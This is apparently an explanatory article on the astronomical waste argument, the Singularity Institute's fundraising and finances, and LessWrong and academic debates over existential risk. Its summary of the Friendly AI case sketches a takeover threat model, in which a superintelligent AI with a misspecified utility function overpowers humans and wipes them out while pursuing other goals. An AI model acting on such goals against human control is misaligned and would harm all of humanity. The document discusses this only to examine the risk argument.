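# Astronomical waste arguments in Singularity Institute fundraising and LessWrong debate

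## The institute, LessWrong and the Oxford group

In ethics, the astronomical waste argument is that an enormous number of people could one day live if humanity survives and settles space, so even a small cut in the chance of extinction seems to outweigh almost anything else a person could do with the same effort. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published the argument in 2003, and over the next decade it became part of a dispute about charity. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit in California, wanted donations for its work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Its main concern was advanced AI. Chiefly between 2007 and 2014, and mostly on the web forum LessWrong, the institute's supporters and critics argued about whether stakes of that size were a good reason to donate to it.

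### The institute and Friendly AI

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, according to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. They first meant to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, then came to think that a machine much more intelligent than people could endanger them. The institute concentrated on this danger from 2005, when it began operating in Silicon Valley. Michael Vassar was its president from 2009 to 2012 and Luke Muehlhauser its executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Anna Salamon was a research fellow. The institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, at the end of 2012 and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

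The institute's aim was Friendly AI, its term for a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. Holden Karnofsky, a critic from the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarized the reasoning as he understood it (Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, 2012). Within 20 to 100 years, somebody may build a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function (a rule that scores possible states of the world), and it will act to bring about whatever scores highest. Humans will not be able to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny subset of what such a rule could score highly, so unless the designers take great care, the rule will omit them and the machine will in effect wipe out humanity while pursuing something else. Someone therefore has to work out how to make the rule friendly before anyone builds the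 machine. They could then use that theory to build the AI themselves or give it to others who were building one.

Karnofsky thought this argument skipped important steps. But Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's post, which is some assurance that its summary of the argument is fair.

When Karnofsky interviewed the staff in February 2011, they had described the mission more briefly, as making sure that somebody built Friendly AI before anybody built unfriendly AI. They were a long way from building anything, and one of their main open questions was how a program could keep rewriting its own code while keeping the same overall goal. They said a construction project could cost several million dollars a year, if they ever had the right groundwork and team. They were also reluctant to publish general knowledge about building intelligent machines, since other people could use it to build an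 unfriendly one first.

### Staff, money and donors

In the same interview the staff put total spending at around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. A Fellows program, which brought people in for a few months to work alongside the staff, cost about $15,000 a month, mostly because the institute housed and fed them. The four salaries come to $226,000 and a year of the program to $180,000, so perhaps $100,000 was left for everything else. (The Summit roughly paid for itself.)

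These were rough figures, and both sides agreed to publish them as such. The figures in the tax returns are somewhat higher. The 2010 return, in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists spending of $644,669 and revenue of $914,898. *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala, 2011), a LessWrong post comparing the institute with Bostrom's group at Oxford, gives revenue figures for 2008 and 2009.

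| Year | Revenue | Spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $426,000 | – | Sotala |
| 2009 | $628,000 | – | Sotala |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | ProPublica |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | ProPublica |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | ProPublica |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | ProPublica |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | ProPublica |

In the years when people argued hardest about it, the institute had a handful of paid staff and a budget that one wealthy person could have covered. The investor Peter Thiel did cover much of it, giving $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the staff said they had taken in over the previous year, or between 36% and 50%. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had also become a donor. By the staff's account, he spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and couldn't find one.

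The institute already depended on a few people in 2007, when three donors gave it $323,000: Thiel $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These figures come from *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a review of the institute's tax filings by a LessWrong member with no affiliation to it. The reviewer had expected a broad base of small donations and admitted to having been completely wrong. The filings also showed that $118,803 was stolen in 2009, close to a fifth of that year's revenue, and that the institute's assets would not have kept it running for a year. The reviewer still found the allocation of funds "highly efficient" and became more willing to donate, though tax filings can't show whether the research was any good.

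Arguments that persuaded LessWrong readers can't by themselves explain how the institute was funded. Members of the forum argued at length about whether a person of ordinary means should give, but 500 of them would have had to give $500 each to match Thiel's contribution for one year.

The institute's small budget also became an argument for donating. When readers of the review discussed his salary, Yudkowsky replied that future intergalactic civilisations would find it pretty stupid that humanity had been "allocating less than a million dollars per year" to the institute.

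### LessWrong, the Oxford group and GiveWell

LessWrong opened in 2009 as a forum about how to form accurate beliefs, notice one's own biases and make good decisions. Its core was the Sequences, a collection of essays by Yudkowsky totaling about a million words. By the end of 2010, the site had received more than a million unique visitors. The institute and the Oxford group both claimed credit for founding it, but Sotala counted it as the institute's achievement because Yudkowsky had created so much of it.

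LessWrong was therefore never a neutral forum. Muehlhauser, commenting under Sotala's post, called the Sequences the best tool he knew for "creating rational transhumanists" (transhumanists favour using technology to go beyond present human limits), and he listed the forum among the institute's ways of finding people who cared about existential risk. Many of the readers who debated donations had discovered the subject through essays by the institute's co-founder. They also scrutinised the institute, and both the review of the tax filings and Sotala's comparison were public attempts by potential donors to decide where to give.

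The Oxford group is the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed within the university's philosophy faculty from 2005 until it closed in 2024. It studied large questions about humanity's prospects, including existential risk, human enhancement and the ethics of new technology. The group was about the same size as the Singularity Institute. One of Sotala's commenters estimated its budget for the year to October 2009 at roughly $711,000. According to the group's annual report, donations made up about half of its income, so the commenter doubled the donations it listed. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg were the only research staff for half of the period from 2008 to 2010.

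The Oxford group's own report for those years highlighted 22 journal articles and counted 34 book chapters and 95 lectures and conference presentations. Sotala found 15 papers on the institute's publications page for the same period, with a single citation among them. He thought the Oxford group's record was a lot more impressive overall, but added that the group was less tightly focused on AI and that the Sequences might turn out to matter more than all the papers from both places together, though nobody could measure this. Muehlhauser saw the two as complementary, with Oxford bringing credibility and peer-reviewed work and the institute free to do odd things that a university wouldn't.

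GiveWell, an outsider to the debate, looks for charities where a donation does the most good, and at the time it concentrated on areas such as international aid. Its readers kept asking about the institute. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that he knew the subject only from reading LessWrong and its parent blog, Overcoming Bias, and from talking to Vassar. He liked the community because many people in it, like GiveWell, thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible and put that above other considerations. He did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, and he never recommended it in these years. But he thought the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that it was a shame many people laughed off the discussion. He was an unusually useful critic because he could not be accused of missing the point.

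### Expected value and the marginal dollar

Nearly all of these people reasoned in terms of expected value. To find the expected value of an action, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

$$EV = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + \dots + p_n v_n$$

In the comments under the GiveWell post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead used the example of voting. In some American swing states, one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the result would significantly affect the lives of 10 million people, the expected number of people a voter affects by turning out is 10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000, which is one. Significantly affecting one person's life is a decent result for a few minutes' effort. But that figure is an average over a very large number of voters, nearly all of whom change nothing and a very few of whom make a huge difference.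 Much of the disagreement between the two sides was about whether a person should act on such an average when the chance is extremely small.

Donors also need the idea of the marginal dollar, the next dollar a charity receives, because its effect can be quite different from the average effect of the charity's dollars. Carl Shulman, who worked with Salamon at the institute, put the cost of a two-year postdoctoral post at Oxford at about $200,000. Bostrom already had his job, so a donor impressed by his books would be paying for the next person the group hired. A commenter who looked back over earlier hires saw "some hits and some misses" from the standpoint of existential risk.

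In 2011, Karnofsky asked the institute whether substantially more funding would lead to substantially more activity. The staff answered that they had no immediate plans for more money, although they liked to keep a slight surplus for opportunities and promising recruits, and their needs could change greatly later. Taken at face value, that answer means an extra dollar in early 2011 would mostly have gone into reserve, no matter how valuable Friendly AI was. By January 2012, Karnofsky wrote, representatives of the institute had implied that it could use more funding but had not explained to him how.

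### Why the forum was receptive

The LessWrong slogan "shut up and multiply" meant that when lives are at stake, one should do the arithmetic and accept the answer, even if it feels wrong. The reasoning was that human feelings don't scale with numbers (a disaster that kills a million people does not feel a thousand times worse than one that kills a thousand), so a person who follows feeling will let many people die to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion.

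Someone who accepts this has given up the most natural reply to an argument from huge stakes, which is that it sounds too strange and unlikely to act on. In an exchange under the GiveWell post, for example, Paul Crowley asked whether, for people who value total utility (the sum of wellbeing across everyone who ever lives), even the most efficient charity for people alive today could match one that achieved a relatively small reduction in existential risk. Another commenter, Ian Turner, objected that this held only if one could be confident that the existential risk charity's work was effective, and said it might even bring about the disaster it was trying to prevent. Crowley answered that a believer in "shut up and multiply" doesn't need confidence, only a non-negligible expected reduction in risk from the donation.

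Crowley's answer is correct on its own terms, as Jonah S., who had sided with Turner, conceded. But the difficulty then lies in estimating the expected value. Turner's worry still applies, because the calculation has to subtract the expected harm from the chance that the charity makes things worse, and nobody had a good way of estimating either the expected benefit or the expected harm. Jonah S. went on to argue that in practice, even by the standard of a careful expected value calculation, a donor has to be especially vigilant about whether an organisation is making a positive difference.

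Robert Daoust had read "Circular Altruism", which Jonah S. had recommended on this point, and many similar essays, but he still thought human rationality too unreliable for questions of this size. He was also suspicious of a preoccupation with future suffering while so much present suffering went neglected.

LessWrong members' habit of explicit calculation also made them willing to listen to critics, at least those who argued in the forum's own style. Karnofsky posted his long 2012 critique only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there. Readers voted it up to 323 points, according to the count beneath *SIAI—An Examination*, while a reply from the institute's side two months later had 71. Members vote for posts they find worth reading as much as for posts they think are right, so the gap doesn't show that most of them sided with Karnofsky. But it suggests they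 wouldn't accept an argument just because it contained a large enough number.

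## What astronomical waste means

The largest numbers in the debate go back to *Astronomical Waste*, in which Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses while it waits to settle space. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars, which now goes unused, to support people with lives worth living. Every year without settlement therefore means that an enormous number of possible people never exist. In the strict sense, astronomical waste is the number of potential lives lost per unit of time that settlement is delayed.

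Bostrom published the paper in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, but a paper with the same title had appeared a year earlier in a transhumanist venue. Walker (2002), in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, announced it as one of the first two papers in an online symposium of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which he edited. The other was by Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, who had tried to estimate the same loss.

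### Counting the lives

Ćirković based his estimate in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* on the starlight of the Local Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom called it the Virgo Supercluster. Its stars together shine at least a trillion times as brightly as the Sun. Processing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on the temperature. At the temperature of deep space, a century of that light would provide enough energy to process about 5 × 10^70 bits. Ćirković assumed that a civilisation could use a tenth of the energy and that one person amounts to 10^23 bits, a figure he took from the physicist Freeman Dyson. On those assumptions, each century of delay loses about 5 × 10^46 human lifetimes.

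Bostrom thought this was too generous for a lower bound, since no known technology could come close to using the energy that way. He counted computers instead, and only kinds for which somebody had already made a strong technical case. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 per second or fewer, and simulating enough of the surroundings to make the experience feel real doesn't add much. So the number of minds that could run at the same time is

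$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

If each simulated person lives for about a century, a century of delay means the loss of 10^38 lives. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

Many people doubt that a simulated person would be a person, and Bostrom gave a second version of the argument that doesn't rely on computers. If 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would mean about 3 × 10^13 fewer lives ("over ten trillion", in his words).

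Ćirković's estimate is more than 10^23 times larger than Bostrom's biological one. Bostrom wrote that the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge. That is true of his own argument, which compares one part of the future with another, so the number of lives per year cancels out. But the number does matter when a donor compares the future with a charity that saves lives today.

### Safety before speed

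Bostrom argued that these figures should not lead a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce, to treat faster technological progress as the top priority. Even on the lower count, settling space one second sooner would be worth ten trillion lives. But humanity might never settle space at all, and it would then lose every century of settlement rather than one second of it.

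His comparison is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the settled future would last T years, each about as good as the next. A delay of D years loses a fraction D/T of the total. Cutting existential risk by an amount Δp adds Δp of the total, in expectation. The two are equal when

$$D = \Delta p \times T$$

If T is a billion years and Δp is one percentage point, D is 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". A year of delay loses at most about a billionth of the future, so a utilitarian should accept a year of extra precautions if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than one part in a billion. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

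Bostrom ranks safety above speed, but that doesn't mean going slowly is safer. Ćirković had pointed out that a civilisation confined to one small region is more exposed to catastrophe, so waiting could add to the risk. On Bostrom's arithmetic, that would be a reason to hurry, but for safety rather than because of the lives lost in the meantime.

### Delay and outright loss

The title of Bostrom's paper refers to the loss from delay, which is smaller than the loss from extinction. By his figures for simulated people, a century of delay would lose 10^38 lives. Extinction would lose all the lives in a billion years of settlement, which is 10^45, or ten million times as many.

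Later writers often used Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for extinction, although strictly it refers to the losses from delay. Carl Shulman, for example, wrote of the expected astronomical waste if a sudden asteroid impact made humanity extinct. A commenter under the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* used "naive astronomical waste perspective" for the view that preventing extinction is enormously valuable. "Astronomical stakes" is a better name for what extinction would lose. A donor who worries about waste in the strict sense has a reason to fund faster technology, whereas the case for donating to the institute was about the stakes, which give donors a reason to fund safety.

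In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave totals instead of rates. He began with a cautious case in which humans never leave Earth and never run minds on computers. If a billion people can live on Earth sustainably and it stays habitable for a billion years, there would be 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each, which is much smaller than his other totals.

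| Estimate | What it counts | Amount | Lost through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ćirković, 2002 | Lifetimes, from starlight | 5 × 10^46 lives | Each century of delay |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Simulated people, Virgo Supercluster | 10^38 lives | Each century of delay |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Biological people, Virgo Supercluster | 10^23 lives | Each century of delay |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Biological people, Earth only | 10^16 lives | Extinction |
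| Bostrom, 2013 | Biological people, accessible universe | 10^34 years of life | Extinction |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Simulated people, accessible universe | 10^52 lives | Extinction |

Even using the Earth-only total of 10^16 lives, cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would save a hundred million lives in expectation (10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8).

For the largest total, Bostrom allowed only a 1% chance that the figure was right and considered a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10^-20. He wrote that this would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10^20 lives. But 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 is 10^30, so he understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. The slip goes against his case and changes nothing in it. It does suggest that nobody has much feel for numbers like these, including the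 people who use them most. (Whether anyone should act on probabilities that small is the subject of the dispute over Pascal's mugging.)

The 2013 article also defined a lost future more precisely. The abstract of the 2003 paper equated safety with the probability that colonisation eventually happens. That is too loose for the danger the institute had in mind, because an AI with the wrong goals might wipe out humanity and then colonise the galaxy itself. In 2013 Bostrom classed it as an existential catastrophe if humanity reached full technological maturity in a permanently and dismally flawed way, and he wrote that intelligence alone isn't enough to make a future valuable. Beckstead later amended the argument to cover any lasting change in how well the future goes.

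### If only people who exist anyway count

The argument so far assumes that creating an extra happy person is a gain, which many people don't believe. On a person-affecting view, we owe concern to people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is bad on this view because of what it does to them, and failing to bring another 10^38 people into existence doesn't wrong anyone.

Bostrom considered what someone with this view should do if nobody now alive will live to see space settled. Extinction would then cut perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion lives (the world population when he wrote), or 240 billion years of life in total. He considered this an immense disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else, so a person should work on whichever problem they could do the most good on.

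Bostrom thought some people now alive might benefit from space settlement themselves, if medicine learned to halt ageing or very advanced AI arrived within a normal lifetime. Because technological forecasts have such a poor record, he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%. Even a 1% chance could have a huge expected value if a person could turn cosmic resources into an enormously long and rich life.

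That depends on how much good the extra resources would do for one individual. Bostrom noted that Bill Gates doesn't seem vastly happier than people with far less money. He replied that future technology might offer new things to spend resources on, such as greater mental capacities and much longer lives, and that nobody knows whether their benefits level off. This is probably the weakest step in the paper, because it relies on kinds of experience that nobody has had.

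A total utilitarian needs only for somebody to settle space eventually. For someone who cares about people now alive, speed also matters, because those people must survive until it happens and many die of old age every day. Such a person has to weigh the deaths during a delay against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took up this trade-off again for people alive today. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans, and he assumed that if it goes well it will cure ageing. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Now compare launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives the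 longer expected life if

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The calculation behind the 97% figure leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, so the figure is not a recommended level of risk. When Bostrom added that option, the best delay was usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk was very high and safety research made slow progress. In his model, an average of 40 years left to live corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. When the risk from AI is already fairly low, cutting it by one more percentage point therefore justifies only about five months of delay. In his 2003 argument, a cut of one percentage point justified 10 million years of delay for a total utilitarian. Giving less weight to later years of life lengthens the best delay in most of his cases, but can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much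 better than life now.

Bostrom hasn't replaced the 2003 argument with this one. In a footnote he cites the earlier paper as showing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view, which also counts people who may never exist. When he posted the working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, on LessWrong, he explained in a note above it that he had planned to analyse the impersonal side too, but had left it for later and might never do it. A reply to a critic in the discussion there described the person-affecting stance as one possible part of a more plausible view. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still read the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances.

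### Lives that add up, discounting and settlement

The impersonal argument has several premises besides the one about creating people. The most basic is that the value of lives adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, however many others there are. Bostrom pointed out that this doesn't require utilitarianism. Someone who values friendship, character or human flourishing reaches the same conclusion, provided one person's flourishing doesn't count for less because many others flourish too.

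The argument depends heavily on the premise that value adds up across people, however. If value instead grew with the logarithm of the population, each tenfold increase would add the same amount. A civilisation of 10^38 people would then be less than four times as good as one of 10^10, and the argument would lose nearly all its force. Bostrom replied that only some significant part of what matters needs to add up, because the total is so large that this part will dominate. That is true, but people who reject simple addition often do so because they don't want one consideration to outweigh all the others.

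The argument also depends on future lives counting for about as much as present ones. Bostrom thought it could still hold with some discounting, but that depends on how soon the large populations arrive. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/23,000 of a life today. Bostrom's 10^38 people are 10^28 times the present population, so if they were all alive in a thousand years, they would still outweigh everyone alive today. In ten thousand years, a life would count for only about 2 × 10^-44 of a life today, and the same 10^38 people would matter less than those now alive. Light takes around 100 million years to cross the supercluster, so a steady 1% rate removes nearly all of the figure. The argument's best defence is probably that most utilitarians see no good reason to care less about people merely because they live later. Bostrom added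 in a footnote that utilitarians might have to compromise on this if an action could affect infinitely many people.

Settlement also has to be feasible, and the region has to be unclaimed. Nobody has built a planet-sized computer or sent a colony to another star, and Ćirković assumed that humanity is the first technological civilisation in the supercluster. Bostrom acknowledged that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have settled it first. Even if space settlement and simulated minds turn out to be impossible, the 10^16 lives on Earth remain, over a million times the number of people now alive, provided humanity lasts something like a billion years.

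### Surviving this century

That proviso is harder to defend. Multiplying 10^16 lives by a small cut in risk makes sense only if avoiding a catastrophe now gives humanity all or much of the billion years, but a civilisation that survives this century could still destroy itself in the next.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, worked out what follows if the danger never goes away, using a simple model that he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century, the same for ever. Humanity gets the value of a century only by surviving it, so the expected value of the future is

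$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century the whole future is worth 4v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose somebody removes all of this century's risk and leaves the later risks alone. Humanity is certain to get v from this century and then faces the same prospects as before:

$$v + \frac{v(1-r)}{r} = \frac{v}{r}$$

The gain is the difference between the two totals, which is exactly v. At 20% risk per century, the future's expected value rises from 4v to 5v, and at 0.1% it rises from 999v to 1,000v. Higher risk makes catastrophe this century more likely but also leaves less future to save, and the two effects cancel. Removing only a fraction f of this century's risk gains fv.

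Saving a century of everyone's lives would still do an enormous amount of good, but the model removes the reason to think that a tiny reduction in risk must outweigh everything else. Thorstad gives the example of cutting this century's risk by one trillionth. If a century contains ten billion lives, that cut is worth a hundredth of a life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty could be worth more.

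*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) makes a related point about Bostrom's hundred million lives: a 10^-8 reduction in risk saves that many only if it reduces the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million (Thorstad's own figure is 1.6), roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many writers on the subject estimate for this century. If the reduction applies to this century alone, and later centuries stay at 20%, then each unit of risk removed is worth v/r, the value of a century divided by the risk per century. With Bostrom's billion people, that comes to 10^-8 × 5 × 10^9, or 50 lives.

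A low chance of surviving the full billion years can be misleading, because the average survival time may still be long. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk of extinction per thousand years. The chance of surviving a billion years is then only about 0.0045%, but the average survival time is 100 million years, a tenth of what Bostrom assumed. That average depends on how low the risk is. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought that a commonly used figure of 0.1% per year was at least ten times too high.

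Later centuries may also be worth more than this one. Thorstad considered value that grows steadily, either by the same amount each century or with the square of time, and left faster growth to an appendix. If value grows with the square of time and the risk is 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5v, which is more but not astronomical. Settling space might instead raise value suddenly. Suppose each century became a million times as valuable after ten centuries, with the risk still at 20% throughout. Humanity would have about an 11% chance of surviving that long, yet removing all of this century's risk would be worth about 100,000 centuries like the present one. Under constant risk, humanity wouldn't last long enough to reach the distant parts of the supercluster, but constant risk doesn't by itself rule out very large stakes.

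Most defenders of the argument reply that the risk won't stay constant. On what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is passing through a dangerous period, with technology powerful enough to destroy it and not yet the means to control that technology, and will be much safer if it gets through. He modelled this with a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period and a lower risk for ever after. These are his results for removing a tenth of this century's risk:

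| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period has to be short, because otherwise humanity probably won't survive it whatever anyone does now. The risk afterwards also has to be very low. If it were one in ten million per century, humanity would last another billion years on average, and the value after two dangerous centuries would be about 160,000v, which is again a very large number like Bostrom's.

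Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a drop. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad found little detail on how that would happen or why it would reduce risk by so much. He also examined an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose as they get richer, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad thought this one of the best arguments available, but he objected that consumption drives the risk in the model, while the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases and AI, come from new technology. Safety technology can add dangers too, since a system for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also direct one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, which people worried about existential risk deny.

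Thorstad's doubts don't settle the matter, because the reply to him works even if the time of perils is unlikely. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% for ever and gives a 10% chance to a drop to one in ten million after two centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16,000v in expectation, nearly all of it from the possibility they think unlikely. The value would be small only if they were extremely confident that lasting safety won't come. Beckstead, as *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes him, thought it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. This seems to me the strongest reply to Thorstad, though the probability of a safe future is still largely a matter of judgement. In May 2025, Mathers was still asking other forum members for a convincing answer in *Is There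 Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*.

Thorstad also set aside the possibility that matters most for the institute, that AI might itself end the dangerous period. In a footnote he gives the example of a single system taking control of civilisation and managing the remaining risks, but says the question is too difficult to address in the space of a paper. A Friendly AI as capable as the institute expected might be able to manage those risks. Surviving the arrival of AI would then secure most of the future, and something like Bostrom's larger totals would apply. If AI is only one in a long series of equally serious dangers, building it safely would still be worth a great deal, but far less than 10^16 lives.

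## What the institute told donors

The institute's fundraisers mostly didn't mention Bostrom's large totals. In its appeals from 2004 and from 2009 to 2011, the institute asked for help in making the arrival of advanced AI go well and told donors that their money would achieve a lot, but it never gave a number for the lives at stake, current or future. Its staff and supporters did give numbers, usually when answering a particular person on a mailing list or on LessWrong.

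### Before Bostrom's paper

The earliest statement of the stakes predates the institute. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a non-profit to bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He defined failure as any event that destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System and so permanently rules out the Singularity. A war that killed billions of people would probably count as "at least a partial failure". Like the astronomical waste argument, his definition puts extinction in a worse category than the deaths of most people alive, though he gave no number of future lives when he set out these goals.

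At that time Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) was the most likely cause of human extinction, and he wanted to build an AI before anyone could use nanotechnology in a war. His target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for most of the project, and noted that even organisations that ask for small donations typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors.

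By 2002 he was putting numbers on the stakes. Dan Fabulich had asked on a mailing list whether his own money was likely to make much difference to immortality research, and doubted that either immortality or the Singularity would come in his lifetime. In his answer, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Immortality and Personal Finance*, wrote that for an altruist the overall odds of success don't matter. What matters is how far one person can move them, for example from 5% to 5.001%. With about six billion people alive, he valued that small step at 60,000 lives:

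$$6 \times 10^9 \times 0.00001 = 60{,}000$$

He also valued one day at 150,000 lives, roughly the number of people who die every day. He didn't compare the two figures, but together they imply how much delay extra safety is worth. One percentage point of extra safety is worth 60 million current lives, or 400 days. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore accept a delay of a little over a year to gain that point, whereas Bostrom's argument allows 10 million years.

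Yudkowsky also appealed to future lives in his message. He wrote that a person might work towards the Singularity to protect a vast future containing some enormous number of sentient beings, which he gave as "illions" with the prefix left blank. One person's six-billionth share of that future would then be worth far more than anything they could add to the happiness of the people around them. If the future holds 10^16 lives, Bostrom's later Earth-only total, that share is about 1.7 million lives. But an equal share doesn't measure the difference one person's efforts make, and Yudkowsky offered no estimate of that difference beyond the 0.001% in his example.

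He also said that people who rejected the argument because they believed there were no existential risks, believed they couldn't influence them, or discounted all lives except those that already exist should plan their lives around themselves and those close to them.

### Who influenced whom

The year before Bostrom's paper came out, a co-founder of the institute had already outlined the argument, including the exception for people with a person-affecting view. He did not have Bostrom's count of lives, and he did not conclude, as Bostrom later did, that future lives make safety far more important than speed.

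This doesn't show that Bostrom took the idea from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's message used the term "existential risks", which Bostrom had introduced in an earlier paper, and Ćirković was estimating the same loss independently of both. All three belonged to a small transhumanist movement in which ideas spread quickly. Bostrom chaired the World Transhumanist Association, and the institute sponsored its 2004 conference. Sandberg, who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, supplied a statement praising the institute's research. It is probably impossible to say who first thought that a huge future makes small changes in risk important.

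The institute was already courting small donors before the paper appeared. In October 2002, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, announced new web pages called "Why Work Toward the Singularity" and "Why Small Donations Matter". The institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, came out in May 2004, after the paper. In it, Emerson (2004), who had just become executive director, called the institute a rare opportunity for "rational philanthropy", arguing that greater intelligence would make every humanitarian problem easier to solve. He gave Alzheimer's and AIDS as examples and did not mention future generations or the settlement of space.

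Emerson was looking for sponsors to match $10,000 in donations, all of it to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. One sponsor had pledged $2,000 so far. Emerson listed roughly $9,000 in donations for March and April, including $7,000 from Edwin Evans.

In the 2004 bulletin, the institute also presented speed as a goal alongside safety, describing work on AI as the way to accelerate the Singularity and Friendly AI as the way to protect it. By the end of 2009, its appeals were about improving the odds, which fits Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed. But Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the danger of AI in the meantime, and that explains the shift at least as well.

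Bostrom most likely gave academic form to a view the institute already held. His paper added a calculation and a clear priority. It also gave the staff a respectable philosopher to quote, and they later quoted him when critics pressed them.

### The matching drives

From the end of 2009, the institute raised money mostly through public drives. In most of these, sponsors promised to match other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to a limit. Vassar had helped arrange one in 2007, before he became president.

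The first of the later drives opened on 23 December 2009. In the announcement, still on MIRI's website (MIRI, 2009), the institute offered donors "unusually good philanthropic returns", which it explained as better odds of a positive Singularity and lower odds of human extinction. Five sponsors put up $100,000. Donors could choose which project to support, and the institute told them that a shortage of money for skilled staff was limiting its work.

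A year later Michael Anissimov, who wrote for the institute's blog, appealed to people interested in "optimal philanthropy", which he defined as getting the greatest future expected benefit to humanity for each dollar. LessWrong readers would have recognised the expected-value reasoning, but Anissimov gave no numbers. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent systems design still more intelligent ones, could change the world as much as human intelligence had. Jaan Tallinn, who was matching donations along with Evans, added that the importance of the institute's work "cannot be overestimated" because humanity has only one shot at the transition to smarter machines. His argument didn't depend on the size of any future population.

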